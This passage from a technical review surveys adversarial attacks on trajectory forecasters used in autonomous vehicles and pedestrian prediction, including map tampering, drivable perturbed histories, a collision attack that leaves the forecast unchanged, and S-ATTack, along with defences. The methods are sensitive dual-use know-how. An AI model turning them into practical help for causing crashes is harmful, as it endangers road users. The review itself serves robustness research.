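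An attacker with a copy of the driving software, or with a private track and a similar car that displays its forecasts, could run the queries properly. But anyone who can read the forecasts can also measure their error, and so doesn't need a method that relies only on yes-or-no answers. DTP-Attack is probably most useful to testers, such as an assessor looking for weaknesses in a sealed system whose manufacturer will reveal only whether each test passed. It may also be a good search method in its own right. In tests by Li and colleagues, it outperformed a particle swarm that had access to the actual error, but they restricted the swarm to perturbations of the size that DTP-Attack had found, so the comparison covers only that range.

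### Altering the map

Since maps make forecasts harder to mislead through driving, an attacker might alter the map instead. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker can modify the map on the server from which the AV downloads it. They point out that the attacker then avoids the danger of driving close to the AV. The attack requires a serious breach of the server, but a single altered map could reach every car that downloads it.

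They attacked four forecasters on nuScenes. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer take the map as an image, while PGP and LaPred take it as a set of points along the lanes. Very faint changes to the image raised ADE by 83% on average, and moving lane points by up to 1 m raised it by 55%. In one scene, Trajectron++ correctly forecast a left turn with the original map but got the direction wrong with the altered one. Without access to gradients, the attacks raised ADE by only 16% and 24%, a much larger loss of effectiveness than Zhang and colleagues saw for attacks on observed histories. An image has thousands of values to search through, far more than a short history.

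The image attack was also easy to counter. A filter that removes details smaller than real map features kept the increase in error below 5%, although an attacker who knew about the filter might do better. Smoothing the lane points removed only about a quarter of the effect.

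## Attack paths that a real vehicle could drive

The attacks on observed histories described so far change recorded positions directly and check physical limits separately. A real car's position depends on how its driver accelerated, braked and steered over the preceding seconds, so later attacks change acceleration and steering and calculate the positions from them. This produces paths that a car could drive, but once the car's past has changed, it may no longer be able to reach the future positions in the recording.

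### Why a limit on position is not enough

Limiting how far each position can move still allows neighbouring positions to shift in opposite directions, as in the constant-velocity example. The acceleration this requires is proportional to 1/Δt², where Δt is the time between positions.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on recordings with positions a tenth of a second apart. With a limit of 0.9 m per position, a search for the largest ADE produced histories with an average acceleration of 53 m/s², more than 5 g, and an average curvature equivalent to a turning radius of about 5 cm. Adding the limits of Zhang and colleagues on speed, acceleration and jerk reduced the average acceleration only to 49 m/s². Those limits were very loose because they depend on the dataset, and this one contains several crashes.

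The problem is much milder on nuScenes, where the interval is five times as long and the same shift requires 1/25 of the acceleration. *AdvDO* re-ran Zhang and colleagues' search there, and 9 to 14% of the resulting paths exceeded the curvature limit. When the search was restricted to realistic vehicle limits, it raised the ADE of AgentFormer with a map only from 1.83 m to 1.88 m, compared with 2.34 m without the restriction.

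The paper's own method raised the error to 3.39 m without breaking the curvature limit, so the older search's weak result doesn't show that drivable paths are nearly harmless. The older search probably did poorly because it shrinks the whole perturbation until it satisfies the tightest limit, which may leave very little of it.

### How acceleration and steering determine a path

A simple vehicle model describes a car by its position (x, y), heading θ and speed v. The driver controls the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. Schumann and colleagues calculate each state from the one before. With a prime for the value one step later, the speed and heading become

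$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \kappa v\,\Delta t$$

and the car then moves a distance v′Δt in its new direction:

$$(x', y') = (x, y) + v'\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta', \sin\theta')$$

*AdvDO* uses nearly the same equations, but updates the position with the old speed and heading, so a change in either affects the position one step later.

Take a car driving straight ahead at 10 m/s, with half a second between positions. The attacker adds 0.4 m/s² during the first interval and changes nothing afterwards:

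| Time | Added acceleration in the last interval | Speed | Altered position | Original position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 10.0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.4 m/s² | 10.2 m/s | 5.1 m | 5.0 m | 0.1 m |
| 1.0 s | 0 | 10.2 m/s | 10.2 m | 10.0 m | 0.2 m |
| 1.5 s | 0 | 10.2 m/s | 15.3 m | 15.0 m | 0.3 m |

The change lasts half a second but shifts every later position by a growing amount. Steering has a similar effect. A curvature of 0.002 per metre (a bend with a radius of 500 m) during the first interval turns the car by 10 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.01 radians, so the car then drifts another 5 cm sideways with each step.

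Moving only one position requires much rougher driving. To be 0.3 m ahead at a single step and back on schedule at the next, this car would have to change its acceleration by +1.2, −2.4 and +1.2 m/s² over three successive intervals. At ten positions per second, the changes would be +30, −60 and +30 m/s². An attack that searches over acceleration and curvature, with sensible limits on both, can't produce such a path.

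The attack first needs the controls behind the recorded path, which it finds by solving the equations backwards:

$$a = \frac{v' - v}{\Delta t}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\theta' - \theta}{v\,\Delta t}$$

Schumann and colleagues then let the acceleration change by up to 2 m/s² and the curvature by up to 0.05 per metre. The resulting curvature may not exceed 0.2 per metre (a turning radius of 5 m), and the resulting acceleration must stay within the dataset's range.

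These equations ignore tyre grip. Sideways acceleration is v²κ, so the tightest permitted turn requires 5 m/s² at 5 m/s but 20 m/s² at 10 m/s, about twice what tyres can provide. Limits on curvature alone therefore guarantee a drivable path only at low speed. The altered histories in these experiments didn't rely on such turns, since their average curvature stayed at about 0.006 per metre, the same as in the unaltered recordings.

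### Drivable histories and simulated crashes

Solving the equations backwards gives poor estimates of the controls when the positions are far apart. A driver can brake and release the pedal within half a second, and this can't be recovered from two positions alone. *AdvDO* therefore first reconstructs a finer path between the recorded points. It starts with straight lines between them, calculates the controls, and adjusts these until the path passes close to every recorded position and stays within a car's limits. Every step of the vehicle model is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a small change in the controls at any moment would affect the forecast.

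The second stage uses this gradient to change the controls over 30 steps of projected gradient descent, increasing ADE. It penalizes paths that move more than 1 m from the original, come close to other vehicles or exceed physical limits. The attacker has full access to the forecaster and knows how everyone else in the scene will move.

The main version of the attack fixes the car's state at the start of the history and lets everything after it vary. A stricter version fixes the present state instead, so the altered history ends exactly as the original did. On the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, the two versions had these effects on ADE:

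| Forecaster | No attack | Present state fixed | Starting state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 m | 2.23 m | 3.39 m |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 m | 2.54 m | 3.81 m |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 m | 2.48 m | 3.20 m |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 m | 2.49 m | 3.58 m |

The paper summarises the main version's results as increases of more than 50% in general error and 37% in planning-aware error, which gives more weight to forecasts that affect the AV's plan. ADE alone rose by 70 to 85%, and its planning-aware version rose by 40 to 53%. The smaller planning-aware increases suggest that much of the added error was in forecasts that mattered less to the AV.

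Two checks suggest that the paths are realistic. Five people with driving licences looked at 50 of them on a map and, on average, judged that 4.4% broke traffic rules. Training AgentFormer on additional paths from the same vehicle model also reduced its ADE on normal histories from 1.83 m to 1.69 m, which suggests that the paths resemble ordinary driving.

*AdvDO* then connected the forecasts to two planners. The rule-based planner keeps the AV in the middle of its lane. The other samples a wider range of paths and uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead and corrects as it goes. In the open-loop test, the AV makes one plan and follows it for 6 s. In the closed-loop test, it makes a new plan every half second, and the attacker has to mislead six consecutive forecasts. These are the numbers of failures in 150 scenes:

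| Failure | Rule-based planner | MPC planner |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, open-loop | 26 | 10 |
| Collision, closed-loop | 12 | 7 |
| Leaving the road, open-loop | – | 43 |
| Leaving the road, closed-loop | – | 23 |

The rule-based planner can't leave the road, but it also can't swerve to avoid an oncoming car, which explains its additional collisions. Replanning reduced every kind of failure, by about half in most cases.

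The paper doesn't report how often the planners failed without an attack. A simple planner that has to follow one plan for 6 s would presumably fail sometimes anyway, so the attack may not have caused all of these failures. The closed-loop test is also only partly closed, because the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the AV does. In one published case, the AV stops for a false forecast and the car behind drives into it, where a real driver might have braked.

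### Leading the altered history back to the real future

Small changes in the controls add up, so a path built from the changed controls can drift from the original. Yin and colleagues object that an *AdvDO* history can therefore end away from where the recorded future starts. Their method, SA-Attack, makes the altered history lead back to the recorded future.

The search first finds positions within 1 m of the originals that mislead the forecaster as much as possible, whether or not a car could pass through them. This rough path, with the real next position attached to its end, serves only as a guide. A virtual car then drives along it by pure pursuit, a standard steering rule in which the car aims at a point on the path some distance ahead. If that point is a distance d to the side and the look-ahead distance is L, the required curvature is

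$$\kappa = \frac{2d}{L^2}$$

Yin and colleagues set the look-ahead distance L to twice the distance the car covers in a second. At 10 m/s, L is 20 m, and reaching a point 1 m to the side requires a curvature of 0.005 per metre, a gentle bend with a radius of 200 m. A limit on how quickly the curvature can change keeps the steering smooth.

The attack raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82% on average across GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on nuScenes and Apolloscape. No path required more than 1.8 m/s² of acceleration, which is within the range of ordinary driving.

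The rebuilding itself may have caused some of this error. The virtual car appears to travel at a constant average speed, and the method takes positions at equal intervals along its path. If so, a car that was braking for a junction would appear to have kept a steady speed, and its forecast would get worse even without a well-chosen perturbation. Rebuilding the original paths the same way, without an attack, would show how much of the increase comes from the rebuilding.

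### Learning what ordinary driving looks like

*EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to produce the altered history instead of relying on a list of physical limits. The network, an autoencoder, compresses a car's path and surroundings into a few numbers and reconstructs a path from them. One number represents the car's timing along the road, three represent the choice between straight on, left and right, and the rest cover everything else. The attack adds noise to these numbers before the reconstruction. Training keeps the numbers within a fixed statistical distribution, which should make the reconstructed path look like normal driving.

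The attack steers the forecast towards a point a short way ahead in the AV's lane, where another car would force the AV to brake or change lanes. This goal is more specific than producing a large ADE.

In 250 tests on Argoverse, another driving dataset, EL-Attack succeeded 89.2% of the time against the forecaster VectorNet and 87.6% against TNT. The rates for SA-Attack were 85.2% and 72.4%. Against Traj-LLM, a 2024 forecaster that includes a pretrained language model, EL-Attack succeeded 41.6% of the time. The paper doesn't state how large an error counts as a success, so these rates are hard to compare with those of other papers.

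In its baseline figures for the two older search attacks, three of the four pairs of ADE and FDE values are identical to those in *AdvDO*, which came from different forecasters on a different dataset. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the comparison with those attacks is weak evidence.

Bai and colleagues' test with a real vehicle is more informative. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, with TNT as its forecaster, while the attacking cars existed only in a connected simulation. On a straight road, the AV forecast something like a U-turn and made an emergency stop. On a bend, it broke traffic rules and then got stuck. These results show that a complete driving system can react badly to such histories. But simulated attackers follow their paths exactly, so the test doesn't show whether a real car could do the same or whether the AV's sensors would record the path accurately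 enough. The paper describes four road layouts and gives no failure rate.

### When the recorded future is out of reach

Even if a real car could drive the perturbed history, the resulting error may not be meaningful, because ADE compares the forecast with the car's recorded future, which followed the unperturbed history.

Schumann and colleagues give the example of a driver who intends to turn left across the AV's path and wants the AV to expect otherwise. An attack may find a history that makes the forecaster predict that the car won't turn. But if that history leaves the car moving too fast to turn, for instance, the forecast is correct, and the attack appears to succeed only because the recording still shows a left turn.

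Even a perfect forecast can have a large ADE under these conditions. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, with positions a tenth of a second apart, and the altered history leaves it 0.9 m ahead of its recorded position. The next recorded position is then only 0.1 m away, and to reach it on time the car would have to slow from 10 m/s to 1 m/s in a tenth of a second, a deceleration of 90 m/s². If the car instead continues at 10 m/s and the forecaster predicts exactly that, ADE is 0.9 m. A change in speed or heading would make the gap grow over time.

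Comparing the two versions of *AdvDO* gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The stricter version keeps the car's present state unchanged, so the car can still reach the recorded future. It added 0.3 to 0.6 m to ADE, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 m for the main version. Some of this difference arises because the stricter attack is weaker, since the latest positions strongly influence a forecast and it can't change where the history ends. But some of it is probably the artefact that Schumann and colleagues describe.

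### Constraining the past and the future together

Their remedy is to change the controls over the whole recording, future as well as past, although the forecaster receives only the past. The altered future must stay within 0.9 m to the side of the recorded path, but the car may be early or late along it. Because the past and future form one continuous drive, a history that made the left turn impossible would push the future beyond this limit, so the search avoids such histories.

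Control limits can't directly keep the car within 0.9 m, so the loss includes a penalty:

$$\ell = -\ln(d_{\max} - d)$$

Here d is the distance from the recorded path and $d_{\max}$ is 0.9 m. The penalty is about 0.1 when d is zero and 2.3 when d is 0.8 m, and it grows without bound as d approaches 0.9 m. If a step would cross the limit, the search halves the step until it stays within the limit.

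Schumann and colleagues tested the method on L-GAP, a dataset from a driving simulator. They used 1,024 left turns that 16 people made in front of or behind an oncoming AV. The forecaster was Trajectron++, trained on L-GAP and nuScenes together because L-GAP contains few other manoeuvres. It received 1.2 s of history and predicted the next 1.2 s. When the goal was to maximise ADE, the results were:

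| What the attack changes | ADE | Largest shift in the history | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | – | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.05 m | 0.77 m | 53 m/s² |
| Positions, with limits from the dataset | 3.07 m | 0.71 m | 49 m/s² |
| Controls, with only the past constrained | 1.03 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls, with past and future constrained | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² |

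Perturbing controls instead of positions removed about three quarters of the error, and constraining the future removed about three quarters of what was left. This is strong evidence that the large errors from position-based attacks on L-GAP depended on physically impossible driving.

However, a realistic attacker could cause an error larger than 0.25 m. When the search targeted FDE instead of ADE under the same limits, ADE reached 0.58 m, so the worst case is at least five times the normal error. A forecast of only 1.2 s also gives errors little time to grow.

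The remedy doesn't completely remove the artefact either, because ADE still measures the distance to the recorded future. The car follows the altered future and may be ahead of or behind its recorded position.

A Schumann and colleagues journal version from 2026 extends the tests to two forecasters and several datasets. In their work on randomized smoothing, Schumann and colleagues also report the constrained attack's effect on undefended forecasters. The second dataset, rounD, contains recordings of German roundabouts, and the target agent there tries to enter in front of the AV:

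| Dataset and forecaster | ADE, no attack | ADE, 0.25 m limit | ADE, 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | 0.47 m | 0.66 m | 2.06 m |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | 1.17 m | 1.87 m | 2.95 m |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 6.34 m |
| rounD, ADAPT | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 0.75 m |

On the roundabouts, Trajectron++ was far more accurate than ADAPT when neither was attacked, but far less accurate under attack. Its error increased 43-fold at the smaller limit, while ADAPT's increased by 22%. Attacks can therefore cause large errors even under realistic constraints. ADAPT had also been robust to attack on roundabouts in *STEP*, but on L-GAP its error rose by 60% at the smaller limit, so its robustness depends on more than its architecture.

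Most of the increase for Trajectron++ on rounD occurs at the smallest limit, much like the odd pattern in *STEP*. Converting the histories to controls and back probably isn't the cause, because the error was only 0.53 m when Schumann and colleagues added random noise to the controls of unattacked histories. However, this error is for an average of 20 forecasts, in which some errors may cancel out.

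### A collision that the forecast misses

Schumann and colleagues also use the altered future for a new kind of attack, the false-negative collision attack. The car takes a path that hits the AV, while its history leads the AV to expect a safe turn. The search minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \min_t \lVert \tilde{y}^t - e^t \rVert + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \tilde{m}^t - m^t \rVert$$

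Here $\tilde{y}^t$ is the car's position on its altered future path, $e^t$ is the AV's recorded position, and $m^t$ and $\tilde{m}^t$ are the forecasts from the original and altered histories, each averaged over its samples. The first term draws the car towards the AV, and the second keeps the forecast close to what it would have been without an attack.

When the attack changed the controls, 72% of the altered paths collided with the AV, but only about 2% of the sampled forecasts did. Position-based versions caused collisions in 71 to 74% of cases. Requiring the history to be drivable barely weakened this attack, unlike the attack on ADE.

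The attack hardly needs to change the history. The largest shift averaged only 5 to 7 cm, so until the forecast the car drives almost exactly as it did in the recording. The dangerous movement comes afterwards. The published results for this attack limit the car's controls but not its future positions, and the control limits allow a lot of movement. At 10 m/s, a curvature change of 0.05 per metre moves a car about 3.6 m sideways in 1.2 s. The reported accelerations cover only the history, so they can't be used to judge how hard the car swerves.

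This makes it unclear how much of the result is a weakness of the forecaster. No forecaster or person could predict that a driver who has behaved normally will suddenly turn into the AV. The paper doesn't include a useful comparison, which would leave the history unchanged and alter only the future. If nearly as many of those paths hit the AV, the attack would mostly be exploiting a driver's ability to change course at the last moment.

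A forecaster could still predict a swerve as one possibility. Trajectron++ produced 100 futures per scene, and a planner could leave more room if some of them ended in a collision. But the attack raised the share that did only from 1.5% to about 2%, so the AV would have had almost no additional warning.

Schumann and colleagues stress that the attack still caused a wrong forecast 1.2 s before a potential collision, which leaves little or no time to react. That figure follows from the experiment's design, because each forecast covers only the next 1.2 s and so can only include collisions within that time. The experiment also tests a single forecast, whereas a real AV would soon make another, which might include the first signs of the swerve.

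With only 1.2 s before the expected impact, an AV travelling at 50 km/h that immediately braked at 8 m/s² would still be almost 6 m short of the impact point when the other car got there. If it took half a second to notice the danger, it would be 2 m short. In the experiment, the AV continues at a constant speed, so only a closed-loop test could determine how many of the collisions it would avoid.

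ADE does not reveal this attack. It was 0.11 to 0.12 m, about the same as without an attack, and FDE was slightly lower than normal. Both metrics compare the forecast with the recorded future, in which the car turned safely. The attack leaves the forecast almost unchanged, so the errors barely change either, even though the car now goes somewhere else.

Suppose at some moment the forecast has the car passing 2.0 m from the AV, the recording has it passing 2.1 m away, and the altered path has the two cars touching. ADE measures the forecast against the recording, so it counts an error of 0.1 m, but the forecast is wrong by 2 m about the car's actual position. Measuring against the altered path would reveal this error but not whether it was dangerous, because ADE ignores direction. Schumann and colleagues therefore count collisions separately, by checking whether the outlines of the two vehicles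 overlap at any step.

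## Pedestrian forecasts pushed into predicted collisions

The attacks described so far alter the path of a car. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, instead attacked pedestrian forecasts and counted a predicted collision between two pedestrians as a failure. Pedestrians very rarely walk into each other, so such a forecast is almost certainly wrong. The method, S-ATTack (for "socially-attended attack"), shifts one pedestrian's observed history by a few centimetres until the forecaster predicts a collision.

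Counting collisions avoids one of the problems with ADE because it needs no recorded future, so it doesn't matter whether the pedestrian could still reach the recorded positions from the altered path. It also tests something these forecasters were designed to do. They use the histories of everyone nearby, and developers often cited a lack of predicted collisions as evidence that their forecasters had learned how people make room for each other.

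The error is a false positive, the reverse of the one in the false-negative attack by Schumann and colleagues.

### The matrix of distances

Let person 1 be the pedestrian whose history the attack alters. The neighbours keep their recorded histories, and the forecaster predicts everyone's future from the altered scene. The attack then measures how far each neighbour j is from person 1 at each future step t:

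$$d_{j,t} = \lVert \hat{y}_j^t - \hat{y}_1^t \rVert$$

These distances form a matrix D with one row per neighbour and one column per step, so ten neighbours and twelve steps give 120 entries. If any entry falls below 0.2 m, the attack has produced a predicted collision. This threshold is strict because the distance is measured between two points, and two people's bodies would touch at a larger distance.

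The search uses projected gradient descent on a loss calculated from D. It stops at the first predicted collision or after 100 rounds. The limit on position changes is 0.2 m, which Saadatnejad and colleagues chose because camera-based methods for locating people have a larger average error. Their definition limits how far each position moves, but the algorithm limits each coordinate separately, so a diagonal shift could reach 0.28 m.

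### Choosing which collision to aim for

A predicted collision could involve any neighbour at any time step, and some collisions require a much larger change to the history than others. The three versions of the attack differ in how they select which collision to target.

Suppose the forecaster is again the constant-velocity one, now with positions 0.4 s apart, as in the pedestrian datasets. Person 1 walks straight ahead at 1.3 m/s. Neighbour B comes the other way at the same speed and passes 0.8 m to the left at the second future step. Neighbour C walks level with person 1 on the right and gradually drifts closer. For three of the twelve steps, the distances are:

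| | Step 2 (0.8 s) | Step 6 (2.4 s) | Step 12 (4.8 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, coming the other way | 0.8 m | 4.2 m | 10.4 m |
| C, walking alongside | 2.4 m | 2.0 m | 1.4 m |

The version without attention simply tries to shrink all the distances together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{none}} = \lVert D \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{j,t} d_{j,t}^2}$$

In this example, the squared distances add up to 138, and B at step 12 accounts for 108 of that. The attack would therefore mostly make person 1 seem to slow down and stay nearer to someone already 10 m behind, which brings the forecast no closer to a collision.

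"Attention" here means a set of weights that tells the attack which entries of the matrix to work on. The hard-attention version puts all the weight on the smallest entry, for neighbour k at step m, and adds a penalty for large perturbations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = d_{k,m} + \lambda_r \lVert \delta \rVert_F$$

Here it would choose B at step 2, at a distance of 0.8 m. If the attack shifts the last observed position by a towards the neighbour and the one before it by a away from the neighbour, the forecast at step t moves by (2t + 1)a, which is only 5a at step 2. Reducing the distance from 0.8 m to 0.2 m therefore requires a = 0.6 / 5 = 0.12 m.

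C is further away, at 1.4 m at step 12, but the forecast moves by 25a at that step. The required shift is 1.2 / 25 = 0.048 m, less than half that for the closest neighbour. C is therefore easier to collide with, because small errors in speed and direction have had six times as long to grow.

The soft-attention version lets the search find such a collision by adjusting the weights along with the perturbation:

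$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t} \tanh(d_{j,t}) + \lambda_r \lVert \delta \rVert_F - \lambda_w \lVert W \rVert_F, \qquad \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t} = 1, \quad w_{j,t} \ge 0$$

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off near 1 after about 2 m. Bringing a distant person slightly closer therefore barely changes the loss, and B at 10.4 m no longer distorts the search. The final term rewards uneven weights, since $\lVert W \rVert_F$ is 0.41 with six equal weights and 1 with all the weight on one entry.

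The weights start out equal. Each entry's pull on the perturbation is the slope of tanh at that distance, multiplied by how far the forecast moves there. This gives 0.56 × 5 = 2.8 for B at step 2 and 0.22 × 25 = 5.4 for C at step 12, so the history first shifts towards C. After it has shifted 2 cm, C at step 12 is as close as B at step 2, and the weights then favour C too. This outcome isn't certain, because the weights start by shifting towards B, the nearest person, and could settle there if they changed quickly enough. Still, soft attention can reach the easier collision, which hard attention can't do in this example.

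### Collision rates for six forecasters

Saadatnejad and colleagues attacked six neural forecasters that appeared between 2016 and 2021. Four of them (S-LSTM, S-Att, S-GAN and D-Pool) used the same recordings of crowds, with nine observed positions and twelve future ones. S-STGCNN used its own version of that data, and PECNet used recordings made from a drone. Each pedestrian in a scene took a turn as the altered one. The collision rate is the share of cases in which the forecast has that pedestrian colliding with at least one neighbour:

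| Forecaster | No attack | Soft-attention attack | Average shift per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| S-Att | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| S-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| S-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

The lower rates for the last two may be due as much to the different data as to the forecasters. Shifts of 3 to 11 cm are small compared with the half metre or so that a person walks between recorded positions.

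Even without an attack, these forecasters predicted a collision in 7 to 16% of cases, far more often than people really collide. Newer forecasters did little better in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024), with 8.8% for AutoBot and 10.1% for EqMotion. That paper counted collisions with the neighbours' recorded paths instead of their forecast ones, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

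On D-Pool, the original study also compared the three losses with random noise:

| Perturbation of D-Pool's input | Collision rate | Average shift per position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | – |
| Random noise | 17.6% | 19.9 cm |
| No attention | 44.7% | 17.9 cm |
| Hard attention | 84.8% | 4.1 cm |
| Soft attention | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |

Most of the gain comes from aiming at one collision at a time. Soft attention improves on hard attention by only three percentage points, with shifts of about the same size, so the worked example, in which a more distant collision is easier to cause, is probably an exception. Targeting the nearest person apparently works well enough in most scenes.

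Even without an attacker, random errors of about 20 cm more than doubled the rate of predicted collisions. The camera-based methods that inspired the limit make errors of similar size, so the result matters for ordinary driving too. However, real tracking errors change more smoothly from one position to the next than this noise, so their effect might be different.

### Reliance on the last observed position

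Saadatnejad and colleagues added noise of up to 0.2 m to one observed position at a time and found that disturbing the last position changed the forecasts most. S-ATTack's perturbations were also largest towards the end of the history.

Other researchers found the same with different methods. Lou and colleagues altered only a car's current state and concluded that changes there have the largest effect on the forecast. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TrajPAC*, sampled many slightly altered histories and fitted a linear function to the resulting forecast errors:

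$$\tilde{\Delta}(X) = X \cdot \alpha + \beta$$

A large coefficient in α marks a coordinate that strongly affects the error. In the scene analysed in detail, the positions closest to the present tended to have the largest coefficients, and the pedestrian's own path usually mattered more than anyone else's. Of the neighbours, those walking away from the pedestrian had the most effect on Trajectron++, while those approaching had the most effect on MemoNet, another forecaster.

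Saadatnejad and colleagues call this over-dependence, but some of it is unavoidable because the last position is the best evidence of where a person is and where they are heading. A forecaster that gave it little weight would react slowly when someone stepped off the kerb. The constant-velocity forecaster is an extreme case, since an error in the last position produces a forecast error 13 times as large after 4.8 s.

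### Transfer, and a rule that prevents collisions

A perturbation computed on one forecaster often caused collisions in another. These are the collision rates for the four forecasters that shared the same data, together with a much older model based on social forces:

| Computed on | Tested on S-LSTM | Tested on S-Att | Tested on S-GAN | Tested on D-Pool | Tested on social forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
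| S-LSTM | 89.8% | 53.0% | 40.8% | 88.4% | 0.69% |
| S-Att | 82.7% | 86.4% | 59.7% | 81.3% | 0.70% |
| S-GAN | 85.1% | 57.8% | 85.0% | 55.6% | 1.30% |
| D-Pool | 68.3% | 70.0% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 0.60% |

Transfer rates between neural forecasters range from 41% to 88%. This is surprisingly high because the search stops at the first predicted collision, so a change just large enough for one forecaster should often be too small for another. D-Pool even predicted collisions slightly more often with perturbations computed on S-LSTM than with its own.

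One possible explanation is that the transferred perturbations were larger than those in the main test. The paper doesn't list their sizes, but in its illustrated example the average shift was 15.1 cm, more than three times the D-Pool average. Size alone can't explain the result, since even larger random noise caused collisions in only 17.6% of cases. The forecasters seem to share a weakness, but exploiting it without access to the model may require larger changes.

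The social-force model, which contains no neural network, treats each pedestrian as a particle drawn towards a destination and pushed away from other people. It predicted no collisions without an attack and almost none with the transferred perturbations, because the repulsion grows as two people approach each other. When Saatadnejad and colleagues set two pedestrians on course to meet, the model predicted that one would slow down in the first few steps, while S-LSTM predicted a collision.

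That experiment used a little random noise instead of a deliberate attack. It was run 1,000 times for each possible meeting time, and both D-Pool and S-LSTM had high collision rates. Collisions are naturally hard to avoid when the meeting comes in the first few steps, but the rates didn't fall steadily for later meetings, and both forecasters did worse than expected around the middle of the forecast.

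The evidence for the social-force model's near-immunity is limited. Nobody in this study ran the gradient search on the model itself, so it faced only perturbations designed for other forecasters. The test also counted only collisions, so it would miss cases where a small change in a person's apparent speed sent the forecast to the wrong place without bringing it close to anyone else. The model is also less accurate than neural forecasters on normal histories. The comparison does support Saadatnejad and colleagues' proposal to combine the two, with a neural network for accuracy and an explicit rule to keep people apart.

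They suggest two explanations for the shared weakness. The neural forecasters have no built-in rule against collisions, and their small training datasets may leave out many situations. Later evidence for the second explanation is mixed. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues found that three of their four car forecasters lost less accuracy under attack after training on a larger and more varied dataset. But those versions were also the least accurate without an attack.

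### When neighbours react

One further test suggests that the forecasters take at least some account of other people. Saadatnejad and colleagues gave the search a fixed copy of the neighbours' original forecasts, so it steered person 1 towards where each neighbour was first predicted to walk. The attack then failed in a scene where it had previously succeeded.

The attack that didn't account for the neighbours' reactions failed because, when person 1 appeared to veer towards someone, the forecaster also shifted that person's predicted path out of the way. In another example, S-Att and D-Pool adjusted the neighbours' forecasts in response to the altered history, while S-LSTM left them unchanged. So at least some of these forecasters have learned to avoid collisions, though not well enough to withstand a search that takes the avoidance into account.

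The paper illustrates the frozen-neighbour test with a single scene and gives no failure rate, so it's unclear how often the neighbours' reactions are strong enough to prevent a collision. These reactions also make a real attack harder, because an attacker on a street would have to know how the forecaster would move every neighbour. In practice, that means having the forecaster and everyone's histories.

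### Smoothing and retraining

S-ATTack doesn't require the altered path to be smooth, so smoothing the history before the forecast is an obvious defence. Saadatnejad and colleagues fitted a fourth-order polynomial to each history and gave D-Pool the fitted positions. The collision rate under attack fell from 88.0% to 61.6%. When the attacker allowed for the defence by smoothing the perturbation in every round of the search, the rate rose to 72.0%.

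The choice of filter explains part of this. A fourth-order polynomial has five adjustable coefficients per coordinate and only nine positions to fit, so it can follow most changes closely, especially at the ends. If only the last of nine evenly spaced positions moves, a least-squares fit retains 96% of the shift. The filter therefore does least to protect the position that the forecasters rely on most. If the last two positions move in opposite directions, as in the example with B and C, the constant-velocity forecast at 4.8 s still moves 62% as far as it would without smoothing. A filter with fewer coefficients would remove more of the attack but also blur real changes of direction.

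Retraining worked better. Saadatnejad and colleagues continued D-Pool's training on a mixture of normal histories and histories altered by S-ATTack. They used a limit of 3 cm here, much tighter than the 0.2 m of the main experiment:

| D-Pool version | Collision rate, no attack | Collision rate, 3 cm attack | ADE, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.3% | 37.3% | 0.57 m |
| Retrained with random noise | 7.5% | 36.1% | 0.57 m |
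| Retrained with attacked histories | 6.5% | 14.7% | 0.60 m |

Retraining with attacked histories removed about 60% of the collisions under attack and a few of those without an attack, but it also increased ADE by 5%. Training with random noise made almost no difference, though it had helped somewhat more against the 2022 attacks on cars.

The retrained forecaster still predicted a collision in about one case in seven, roughly twice its rate without an attack. The table also does not cover shifts above the 3 cm limit, so it is unknown whether retraining protects against them. Many of the successful attacks on D-Pool in the main experiment must have used such shifts, since the average there was 4.2 cm.

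### What a predicted collision would mean for an AV

In a predicted collision, both people's positions are forecasts. The experiments include no AV, no planner and no real or simulated impact. If the forecaster predicts that two people will bump into each other on a pavement, a passing AV has no obvious reason to react.

The danger to an AV would come from the altered forecast. In the worked example, a shift of 4.8 cm moved the forecast 1.2 m sideways, which could make a pedestrian walking along the kerb appear to be heading into the road. The AV might then brake for no reason. The opposite error, forecasting that a pedestrian who is about to cross will stay on the pavement, would be far more serious. The study's tables of attack results give collision rates and perturbation sizes, but not how far or in which direction the forecasts moved, so they can't show how often either error would occur.

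An attacker could target the AV directly by replacing the neighbour with the AV's planned path. Lou and colleagues use this kind of loss for a car, minimising the average distance between the car's forecast path and the AV's planned path. Applying it to a pedestrian would make a predicted collision relevant to the AV's braking, but only a test with a planner could show whether the AV would brake.

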